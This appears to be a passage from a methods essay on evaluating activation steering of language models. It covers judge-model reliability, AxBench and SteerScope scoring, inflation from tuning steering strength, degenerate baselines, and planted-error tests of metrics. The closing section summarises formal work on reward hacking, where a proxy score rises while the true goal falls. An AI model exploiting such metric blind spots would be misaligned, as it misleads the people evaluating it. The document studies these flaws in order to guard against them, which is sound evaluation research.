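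A judge can follow its instructions correctly and still give a misleading grade. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, has a judge rate from 0 to 2 whether a text contains the target concept, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". If the concept is carrots, a text that only repeats the word "carrot" can therefore earn a high grade.

The instruction makes sense as one part of an evaluation. If a single grade covered both the concept and the grammar, a 1 could mean either a clear sentence that barely mentions carrots or a garbled one that mentions them repeatedly. Separate grades distinguish these cases, but the concept grade is then meaningful only alongside a fluency grade for the same text. *AxBench* also collects a fluency grade and combines it with the others.

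The prompt is also somewhat inconsistent. A 2 requires "stronger and more natural integration" and awkward mentions get a 1, so a judge could reasonably give a loop either grade. An evaluator who wants to ignore coherence should define the top grade by how much of the text concerns the concept.

Using a stronger judge can't make up for asking it a badly chosen question. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a model using a strong judge and a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

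### Agreement with people on steered text

Most tests of judges use normal answers, so two checks on steered text are especially useful. Macocco and colleagues divided about 1,200 texts among themselves and graded them from 0 to 2 with the same instructions as their judge, an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts a difference of two points as twice as bad as a difference of one:

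κ = 1 − (average difference between grades / average difference expected by chance).

| What they graded | Kappa | Same grade | One gave 0, the other 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.779 | 84% | 55 texts |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 85% | 15 texts |
| Following the instruction | 0.456 | 69% | 45 texts |

Fluency has a lower kappa than concept, even though the judge and the human raters gave the same grade slightly more often for fluency. The figures imply that the fluency grades were bunched together, so chance alone would have produced more agreement. The human raters' average kappa with each other was 0.82 on 30 texts that they all graded.

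Much of the disagreement about instruction following came from 176 texts that a person graded 1 and the judge graded 2. Many of these texts only elaborated on the wording of the request. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular one. The judge's interpretation is defensible, and a clearer definition of success might have prevented much of the disagreement. The judge also graded leniently overall, giving 72% of texts the top grade for following the instruction.

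The *AxBench* check was smaller, with five people each rating 30 steered texts from one Gemma 2 model. Yang and colleagues, whose test suite for steering uses the same judge prompts, report a correlation of 0.58 between the ratings of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and those of people, and 0.57 between one person's ratings and another's. The judge therefore did about as well as another person would have. But the human ratings weren't very consistent, and a sample of 30 texts has a 55% chance of containing no example of a failure that affects one output in 50.

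Larger samples don't fully solve this problem, because an average treats all errors alike. Suppose people accept 700 of 1,000 outputs and reject 300, and a judge makes 30 errors in each direction. Its kappa is 0.86, whether the 30 wrongly approved texts are all borderline cases or include all ten empty outputs in the sample. If stronger steering then makes 300 of 1,000 outputs empty, a judge that approves empty text will approve all 300, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier kappa.

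*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested its judge on planted answers that never reached a conclusion. One version of the judge was 95.3% accurate on regular answers but wrongly approved 15.1% of the planted ones. Adding checks by ordinary software reduced that rate to 11.5%.

### A procedure for using judges

An evaluator should use separate prompts to ask the judge whether the text is readable, whether it shows the target behavior, and whether it does what the user asked, so that one grade doesn't influence another. The readability question needs an explicit option for empty or broken text. For summaries, the evaluator can also ask whether each claim appears in the source. Software can flag empty replies and obvious loops before the judge runs.

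The next step is to plant broken answers among the real ones, including blanks, single symbols, an opening phrase without a solution, loops of the target word, fluent text on another subject, and a polite sentence that could answer anything. Each kind needs its own acceptance rate, since an average would have hidden Qwen3.6's tendency to accept brackets. If a judge accepts none of 100 planted answers of one kind, its true acceptance rate for that kind could still be about 3%. The test also needs good answers, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would get a perfect result.

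Two judges from different model families are better than one, mainly because their disagreements show which texts a person should read. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their errors can overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges shared so many errors that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If two judges each accept 10% of broken texts, both will accept about 1% when their errors are unrelated, but as much as 10% when they share the same weakness.

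A person then reads two samples of the outputs. The first is random and gives an estimate of how often outputs fail. The second should come from the extremes: the shortest and longest outputs, those with the lowest and highest perplexity, those with top grades for the target, and those on which the judges differ by two points. Failures will be overrepresented in the second sample, so it can't be used to estimate a rate, but it is much more likely to reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant. The reader shouldn't know which model wrote each text or what grade it received.

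If the outputs are supposed to vary, the judge also has to grade them in groups, such as the groups of eight described earlier. A planted group of eight copies of one good answer should get top grades for readability and the lowest grade for variety.

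## Weighing the intended effect against lost capability

An evaluator who grades the target effect and readability separately gets several scores for each output. Steering usually raises one score and lowers others, so the evaluator has to decide how much loss of fluency or mathematical skill to accept for a stronger effect, such as more mentions of carrots. Most studies make this tradeoff with a formula that combines the scores, but some formulas rate a broken model highly even when every individual score is accurate.

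### How *AxBench* combines three grades

*AxBench*, the steering benchmark from the previous section, uses 500 concepts per test. Its judge gives each response three grades from 0 to 2, for the concept (C), for how closely the response relates to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three grades is zero. The table compares it with the ordinary arithmetic mean. The responses are invented replies to a request for a story, with carrots as the target concept.

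| Response | C | I | F | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good story about carrots | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A good story with one awkward mention of a carrot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| A clumsy text about carrots that is barely a story | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Story-like fragments about carrots that make no sense | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A good story without carrots | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

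The score includes fluency because of fragments like those in the fourth row. Without that grade, *AxBench* explains, a model could score well with fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction but are incoherent to people. The researchers had also tried asking the judge for a single overall grade, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction.

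The last two rows both score 0, which makes low averages hard to interpret. A method can get mostly zeros because it barely changes the model and the concept is missing, or because it damages the model so much that the text is unreadable. Only the three separate averages can show which happened.

The harmonic mean also depends on the judge giving broken text a zero. If a judge gives text that keeps repeating a phrase about carrots 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 1 for fluency, the text scores 1.2. That is higher than the average of about 1.07 for prompting, the best method in the comparison, on the larger of the two Gemma 2 models in *AxBench*.

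None of the three grades covers accuracy. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model why people can see stars in the countryside but not in the city, with "numerical references or identifiers" as the target concept. The model steered with their method, FLAS, mentioned 181,000 artificial lights, $1,200 in damages and 75 stars in rural areas, and its answer scored 1.2. A prompted model explained light pollution without any numbers and scored 0. Jin and colleagues present this as a success for steering, which it is under the benchmark's rules. But people can see a couple of thousand stars from a dark place, not 75, so the answer that scored 0 would have been more useful to a reader.

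### Averaging the outputs or averaging the criteria

Suppose steering turns half of a model's outputs into loops about the concept, graded (2, 0, 0), and leaves the other half unchanged, graded (0, 2, 2). No output is readable text about the concept. If the evaluator computes the harmonic mean for each output and then averages, the result is 0. If the evaluator first averages each criterion across outputs, all three averages are 1, and so is their harmonic mean. That is higher than the score of any activation steering method in *AxBench*.

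A less extreme mixture shows a similar gap. Take five responses to prompts about one concept:

| Response | C | I | F | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.24 |

The average of the five scores is 0.24, but the harmonic mean of the three averages in the bottom row is 1.02. Averaging the criteria first can overstate the average of the outputs' scores but never understate it, because the harmonic mean is a concave function.

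*AxBench*, Jin and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues' test suite for steering all score each response before averaging. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) average each criterion over a concept's five test prompts, then take the harmonic mean of those averages. They nevertheless compare their results with the published *AxBench* scores.

Their subject is sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into thousands of features, each with a direction that can serve as a steering vector. *AxBench* had found these directions poor for steering. Arad and colleagues argue that researchers had picked the wrong features, because a feature that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. They therefore kept only features that raised the probability of related words in the output. These are the scores for the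 larger Gemma 2 model, steered at layer 20 or layer 31:

| Steering with sparse autoencoders | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| *AxBench*, published scores | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selection gives about a threefold improvement over the published scores, but only 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31 over Arad and colleagues' own run with all features. The selected features also cover fewer concepts, since each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature. Selection probably helps, but the first two rows should be roughly equal and aren't. Arad and colleagues suggest that different prompts or unstable judging caused the gap. They also used a different judge model, and their order of averaging would raise the scores too.

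### How the choice of strength inflates a result

Damage tends to grow with steering strength, so a method's score depends heavily on the strength chosen for the test. In *AxBench*, raising the strength lowered the relevance grade for every method. Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering had already described a moderate range of strengths that largely preserved a model's capabilities. Looking for such a range is reasonable, but the search can inflate the reported score.

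Luck is one cause, as in the earlier example of choosing among 100 settings. *AxBench* tries 14 strengths for each concept on five prompts, keeps the best one and reports its score on five other prompts. Reporting the score from the first five prompts would substantially inflate the result. In Jin and colleagues' main run, scores for the same concept had a standard deviation of about 0.43 from prompt to prompt, so an average over five prompts has a standard error of about 0.19. If all 14 strengths were equally good and their errors independent, the best one would appear about 0.33 points better than it really is on the prompts used to choose it. Most of the steering methods in *AxBench* have an average score below 0.33.

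Yang and colleagues choose the strength on the same prompts that they use to report results, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. But they choose only one strength per method, based on 5,000 responses at each strength, so luck should raise the reported results by no more than about 0.02.

Tuning the strength separately for each concept raises the average score even without luck. Suppose one concept scores 1.2 at strength 1 and 0 at strength 2, while another scores 0 at strength 1 and 1.2 at strength 2. The average is 1.2 if each concept gets its best strength, but 0.6 if both get the same one. The higher average is right only for a developer who will tune every concept before use. Jin and colleagues point out that tuning per concept can hide how sensitive a method is to steering strength, and they test FLAS at one fixed strength. Their comparison scores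 for other methods come from earlier papers, which often tuned per concept.

A third kind of inflation comes from taking the best value of each metric separately. A table might list the highest concept grade, reached at strength 4, next to the highest fluency grade, reached at strength 0.5, even though no single strength produces both. Every number in a row should come from the same strength.

The rule for choosing a steering strength can favor broken text. Arad and colleagues count the concept-related tokens in a text of up to 20 tokens and divide by the text's perplexity. A readable text with two such tokens and a perplexity of 20 scores 0.1. A text that repeats "hair" 20 times, as one of their outputs nearly did, scores 10 if its perplexity is 2. They avoid this by discarding any strength at which texts contain more than three related tokens on average, without which the rule would have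 selected strengths that produce repetitive text.

The decoding settings are part of the operating point too. *AxBench* notes that steering studies often apply a repetition penalty during decoding, and argues against this because ordinary users don't apply one. The penalty can break up loops that the same model would write in normal use.

### Capability tests that don't make the model write

Many studies check for lost capability with a multiple-choice test, often MMLU. The usual scoring method gives the model a question with options A to D and compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. The most probable of the four counts as the model's answer, even if the model would almost certainly have written something else.

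The softmax formula from the first section shows how little this can reveal. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

p(A) / p(B) = exp(s(A) − s(B)),

and the logits of all other tokens cancel out. Suppose a model gives the correct letter B a probability of 70%, each other letter about 10%, and the word "carrot" 0.001%. Steering then adds 20 to the logit of "carrot" and changes nothing else. The probability of "carrot" rises to 99.98%, while B falls to 0.014% and the other letters to 0.002% each. The model would now answer nearly every question with "carrot", but B is still the most probable of the four letters, so its test score doesn't change at all.

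Real steering usually acts on earlier layers and can also change the order of the letters. Accuracy may then fall, but it won't necessarily fall when the text breaks down. The test also ends after one token, whereas a loop takes several tokens to develop.

Tests that require a written answer are better at detecting broken generation. For example, scoring software can extract the final result of a mathematics problem or check whether a response follows a formatting rule. But these tests can count some harmless changes as failures. If a steered model solves a problem correctly and then adds a remark about carrots, a simple program may extract the wrong text as the answer.

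### SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods

SteerScope, a test suite Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the broadest of these comparisons. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Of its 15 metrics, one grades the target concept, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training examples.

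The software combines the eleven side effects into one composite number by expressing each loss as a share of its metric's full range and taking the unweighted average. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their full range.

Yang and colleagues test each method that has an adjustable strength at up to 14 strengths and plot the composite against the concept grade, which gives a trade-off curve. Methods without an adjustable strength, such as prompting, get a single point.

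One of the strongest steering methods, A-PSR, learns a direction and lets the strength vary from token to token. At its best overall strength on the larger model, it raised the concept grade by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. On the smaller model, it raised the grade by 1.20 points, with a side effect of 0.11. A-PSR beat prompting on both the concept grade and the *AxBench* score. But every activation steering method that had a higher concept grade than prompting, including A-PSR, also had a larger composite side effect.

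An evaluator who cares more about mathematics than about bias might not choose equal weights. To test whether the weights mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights in each of three ways and recomputed every composite. They then checked whether any method at any strength dominated prompting, meaning it had both a higher concept grade and a smaller composite. The table shows how often no method dominated prompting.

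| Random weights | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any weights equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Mostly concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

So the result hardly depends on the weights unless an evaluator cares about only a few side effects. But avoiding domination is a weak requirement, because a method that does very little damage is hard to dominate even if it also has little effect. A-PSR isn't dominated by prompting either, because its concept grade is higher. The experiment shows that steering hasn't made prompting obsolete for this task, but not that prompting is better for someone who needs the stronger effect.

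Trained methods generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute a direction without training, such as by taking the difference between two averages, but they can need more examples. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR improved the larger model's *AxBench* score by 0.91, less than the 1.06 from prompting.

The side effects were often larger in languages other than English. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, keeping each method's strength fixed. The table gives some results for the smaller model, graded from 0 to 2. It lists the English grade first, then the average for the other four languages. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept, and DiffMean is the common method from the first section.

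| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The target effect of all four methods carried over almost completely to the other languages. HyperSteer did more than twice as much damage in Korean or Italian as in English, but an evaluator who measured only the concept would conclude that it works equally well in all three. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency.

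### How far SteerScope's result extends

Both models in *SteerScope* are small and date from 2024, so stronger models may respond differently. In *AxBench*, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while most steering methods barely improved. Prompting might therefore be even harder to beat on current models, but neither study tested this.

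SteerScope used a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, to grade responses for concept, relevance and fluency. Responses were limited to 128 tokens, so the judge could not detect loops that start later. The mathematics problems all came from the easiest level of the MATH test. The confidence intervals account for the choice of concepts but not for differences between training runs. SteerScope tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because of its cost.

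The FLAS results show how much a ranking can depend on such details. Jin and colleagues report that FLAS beat prompting on concepts it hadn't seen in training, by 1.015 to 0.762 on the smaller Gemma model and by 1.113 to 1.091 on the larger one. The lead on the smaller model is substantial, but the lead on the larger one is only 0.022, and the prompting score comes from an earlier paper that may have used other concepts. On the smaller model, the choice of 100 test concepts alone could move the FLAS score by almost 0.04 in either direction.

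In SteerScope's English test on the larger model, FLAS improved the *AxBench* score by 0.85, while prompting improved it by 1.03. FLAS probably did worse there because Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts, whereas Jin and colleagues used about 16,000. In a separate test on the smaller model, FLAS overtook prompting between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. Both groups' results can therefore be correct, since they measure FLAS after different amounts of training. Jin and colleagues also used only the three *AxBench* grades, so their results don't show how FLAS affects the model's mathematics or factual knowledge.

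Adding a concept is also only one use of steering, and the one best suited to prompting, since a user can just ask for carrots. Steering may work better than prompting for removing a behavior. *AxBench* cites a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) in its code. Steering with sparse autoencoders gave the best trade-off of the methods they compared.

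### What an average of side effects can hide

Even a useless model would have a composite well below 1, so 0.12 is larger than it seems. The next table illustrates this with invented scores on SteerScope's eleven metrics for an unsteered model and a broken one. The broken model writes only gibberish and picks randomly among answer options, and the judge counts gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal.

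| Metric | Unsteered | Broken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the instruction | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA, two options) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
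| Bias when the context is ambiguous | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Bias when the context is clear | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Harmful requests answered | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Composite | | | 0.35 |

The broken model's composite side effect is only 0.35 because it improves on four of the eleven metrics (see the section on behaviors a model should have lost) and guessing limits how far its scores can fall on several others. SteerScope scores five of the metrics (knowledge, language understanding, truthfulness and the two kinds of bias) from the probabilities of the answer options. If steering ruined the text but didn't change the order of the options, those five losses would be zero and the composite would be 0.28. A composite of 0.12 therefore represents considerable damage.

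Very different models can also have the same average. One model might lose 12 percentage points on each of the eleven metrics. Another might lose 90 points in mathematics, 42 in following precise instructions, and nothing elsewhere. Both have a composite of 0.12, but the second is useless for arithmetic. A model that loses 60 points in mathematics and gains 10 on each of six other metrics has a composite of zero.

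Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved other abilities. On the smaller model, steering toward certain concepts slightly raised MMLU accuracy, and steering in the opposite direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. They suggest that the injected concept interacts with what the test measures. A composite score would subtract such a gain from damage elsewhere, but a few extra points on MMLU don't help a user who needs working arithmetic.

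The methods also ranked differently depending on which side effect was measured, especially on the smaller model. Refusals of harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most of the other metrics. This is a good reason to publish all eleven numbers next to the average.

### Minimum scores, matched comparisons and curves

An evaluator can replace the average with a floor for each metric. For example, they might choose the setting with the strongest intended effect among those where no capability falls by more than three percentage points. A large loss in mathematics then disqualifies a setting regardless of gains elsewhere. Floors have to be strict enough to catch real losses but loose enough to allow for noise. If each of eleven metrics independently has a 5% chance of falling below its floor through noise, a harmless intervention has a 43% chance of failing at least one. Testing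 the failed metric again on new questions helps distinguish noise from real losses.

Floors suit a developer who has to decide whether to use one intervention. For comparing two methods, it is better to match them on either effect or cost. Suppose the evaluator measures two methods at three strengths each:

| Method | Strength | Gain in concept | Composite side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 0.5 | 0.01 |
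| A | Medium | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A | High | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| B | Low | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| B | Medium | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| B | High | 1.2 | 0.20 |

When both methods have a gain of 1.0, B is better because it does less damage. When both have a side effect of 0.03, A is better, with a gain of about 0.6 (interpolated between its first two strengths) compared with 0.4 for B. Only A can reach a gain of 1.4. A study that reported only one strength per method could make either one look better.

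Comparing models at the same level of intended effect works only if the evaluator counts only readable outputs that show the effect. Comparing them at the same level of lost capability requires a measure of loss that rises when the model breaks. Output perplexity is unsuitable because repetitive loops lower it, which would make a broken model appear to have lost little capability.

A full trade-off curve contains both kinds of matched comparison and lets readers choose the point that suits their use. It takes more computation because every capability test has to run at every strength. Yang and colleagues limited the computation by running their four most compute-intensive benchmarks on 50 concepts instead of 500. The tested strengths also have to be close together where the curve bends. If a model works well at a strength of 2 and is broken at 3, a straight line between those two points shows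 a gradual decline that may not exist.

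## Testing the measurements and reporting the result

A trade-off curve is misleading if the metrics on its axes give good scores to bad text. An evaluator can check for this beforehand by running output known to be bad through every metric and listing which outputs get good scores. This takes little work because producing that output requires no training and no one has to debate its quality.

### Degenerate baselines

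A degenerate baseline is a deliberately broken or empty generator, such as Periodic-400 or the program that gave judges the same reply to every request. Suppose a developer is steering a model to mention carrots and wants to check that its text stays readable and harmless. The table shows how some baselines should score, based on how the metrics work. "Passes" means scoring at least as well as normal text or, for the detector, normal text about carrots.

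| Output | Output perplexity | Distinct 4-grams | Carrot detector | Few harmful replies | Difference between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | No score | No score | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The same good text about carrots every time | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "Carrot" repeated | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Good texts about carrots, words shuffled | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
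| The model at excessive strength | Depends on how it breaks | Depends on how it breaks | Usually passes | Usually passes | Depends on how it breaks |
| The untouched model | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The fixed text fails only in the last column and the shuffled texts fail only in the first, so an evaluation needs both metrics to reject both kinds of text. Empty text needs its own rule, because software that skips outputs without a score will leave them out of the average without warning. The unmodified model belongs in the table because its carrot score shows how often the model mentions carrots without any intervention.

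The gap between the scores of good and bad output also has to be large compared with the noise. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) tests this in benchmarks for models still in training by dividing the gap between the best model and random guessing by the noise in the scores. For steering, an evaluator can replace random guessing with the best-scoring degenerate baseline. If normal text scores 0.60 on a fluency metric, looping text scores 0.54 and repeated runs differ by 0.05, the gap is only 1.2 times the noise.

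*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows that a constant answer is a useful baseline for benchmarks with fixed options. A small Llama model had to decide whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it, and it never recognized a contradiction. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. Steering raised its accuracy on contradictions from 0% to 100%. But the researchers steered the model only on questions where "contradiction" was correct, so a program that always answers "contradiction" would also have scored 100%.

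They then steered the model on questions where the statement did follow, which it had answered with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now called many of these statements contradictions too, so the steering had mostly made that answer more likely.

Yuan and Vlachos turn this into a general test. The evaluator finds tasks that the model already does well and that have the same possible answers, steers the model on all of them, and checks whether its new wrong answers are mostly the one that steering was meant to produce. Trivia questions wouldn't reveal the problem, since "contradiction" is never a plausible answer to them.

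### Planting errors in good text

Degenerate baselines are bad throughout, so they can't show whether a metric detects smaller faults. An evaluator can test this by adding one known error to good text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did so for open-ended writing, translation and summaries in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. (This is not the He group that compared confidence rewards.) A metric fails a test if it scores the damaged texts no worse than the originals. When the researchers could vary the amount of damage, the score also had to fall steadily as the damage grew.

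Most metrics passed most of the tests, but some of the failures were severe:

| Change to the text | Metric | Original | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by the 10 most common 4-grams in random order | GPT-2 perplexity (lower is better) | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Replaced by the 100 most common 4-grams in random order | GPT-2 perplexity | 25.6 | 18.2 |
| Ten random tokens at the start | MAUVE with GPT-2 | 0.961 | 0.949 |
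| Ten random tokens at the end | MAUVE with GPT-2 | 0.961 | 0.005 |
| Ten random tokens at the start | MAUVE with RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.037 |
| Summary replaced by praise for itself | UniEval | 0.864 | 0.905 |

The tests also helped explain the failures. MAUVE represents a text by the language model's features at the last token, and GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby tokens, so those features barely reflected an error at the start. RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, detected the error wherever it was. UniEval scores a summary using a trained model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it, and the fake summary began with "Answer: Yes". ROUGE-L, which only counts shared words, dropped from 0.286 to 0.126 on the same text.

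BERTScore, which compares a text with reference texts, did not penalize summaries whose endings had been cut off. The remaining text matched the references better, so precision (the share of the summary that has a match in the reference) rose and canceled out the fall in recall (the share of the reference that the summary covers). He et al. recommend reporting both precision and recall, and using several metrics with different blind spots.

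Passing every test doesn't make a metric good. BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences, passed all the translation tests, although newer metrics agree better with people's ratings. He et al. also warn that their list of errors is incomplete.

*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) used the same approach for degenerate text. GPT-4o wrote deliberately repetitive, incoherent or bland replies to 20 questions. The paper's own measure, which uses fractal geometry to estimate how complex a text is to a language model, gave all three kinds clearly lower values than normal replies. But a model asked to write incoherently may do so differently from one that has broken down, so planted errors should include real outputs from excessive steering.

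### Successors that test judges

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests language models as judges by damaging good answers in ways such as cutting them short, shuffling their sentences or padding them with repeats. The original is the right choice by construction, so no one has to label the answers. When a small Qwen judge picked a winner, it chose the original 81.5% of the time in English but only 66.0% in Swahili. It preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, though these last two figures each rest on only 40 judgments.

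*BabelJudge* combines such results into a reliability score, but its penalty for padding applies only when a judge picks the padded answer more than half the time. The Hindi result therefore did not lower the judge's score.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a small Qwen judge on 493 pairs of answers, each with one answer written to satisfy a criterion and one written to violate it. The judge was right about both answers in 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each answer. It was wrong about both in 17.8% of pairs and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest.

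In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) also made changes that shouldn't affect the grade, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing. None of the four judges they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. They tested layout changes on three of the benchmarks, and these changes caused the most trouble on two. The samples were small. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 11 of 16 records of AI agents at work that the researchers had altered so that the agent broke the rules, which is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 86%.

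A fixed set of planted changes doesn't suit every judge, because adding relevant detail to a summary, for example, should raise its grade for coverage but lower its grade for brevity. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) had Claude Opus 5 read each judge's instructions and write tests to suit them, and had another model check the tests. These tests found faults in all five judges, including those for toxicity and professionalism, where the fixed tests from *Judge Reliability Harness* found none. For faithfulness to a source, the ranking of 11 judge models by their results on these tests had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking by human labels, compared with 0.10 for the fixed tests.

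No person checked the new tests, and each judge graded each text only once. A single bad verdict was enough to count a type of test as having found a fault, so some of the faults could be noise.

### Four requirements for evaluating steering

Even a metric that passes these tests can measure the wrong situation. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, set out four requirements:

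1. The model should write freely, as it will in use.
2. The evaluation should take into account how confident the model is in its words.
3. Scores for different behaviors should be comparable.
4. The evaluation should include an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

Their examples explain the first two. They steered a Llama 2 model to accept changes to its programming. It agreed when the question offered "Yes" and "No" as options, but when the same question had no options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without authorization. In another test, they steered the model toward short-term rewards and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. It chose "the latter", so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39% at that point, so another run could easily have produced "immediate".

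Pres and colleagues also built an evaluation that measures how steering changes the probability of prewritten good and bad answers. They used it to find that one intervention made both kinds less likely. Counting only the bad answers would have hidden this. But the model doesn't write anything in this evaluation, so the evaluation only partly meets the first requirement and can't detect loops.

Later benchmarks mostly meet the first, third and fourth requirements:

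| Benchmark | Free writing | Confidence | Common scale | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | Yes | No | Yes | Prompting and fine-tuning |
| SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues | For the target and some side effects | Only in tests with answer options | Yes | Unsteered model, prompting, and a direction from randomly sorted examples |
| Xenos and colleagues | Yes | No | Within each group of behaviors | Unsteered model and prompting |

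The second requirement is the one most often left out. An evaluator can meet much of it without access to the model's probabilities, by sampling several outputs per prompt to see how often the behavior appears.

Testing a steered model on text it writes can change the conclusions drawn from two-option questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose its steering settings with two-option questions and then had the models write their own answers. Flattery rose and fell with steering as intended, but for hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08. The study also had to remove 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit, a failure that two-option questions could not have revealed.

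### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible to design a metric without blind spots. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. The pair is unhackable if this never happens, although policies that tie on one reward may differ on the other.

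In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and it earns one point for each room it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same set of rooms.

This guarantee fails when robots can choose at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Another cleans the attic and the bedroom on 60% of days and does nothing on the others, so it averages 1.2 on both rewards. The second robot has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

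Skalse and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies are allowed, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or, trivially, when one of them gives every policy the same value.

The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. Suppose the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy A is best on both rewards and some policy Z is worst on both. Following A with probability λ and Z otherwise gives every value in between as λ goes from 0 to 1. Suppose another policy M has the same true reward as the mixture with λ = 0.3 and the same proxy reward as the mixture with λ = 0.7. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then has a higher true reward than M but a lower proxy reward, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore match the same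 mixture on both rewards, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

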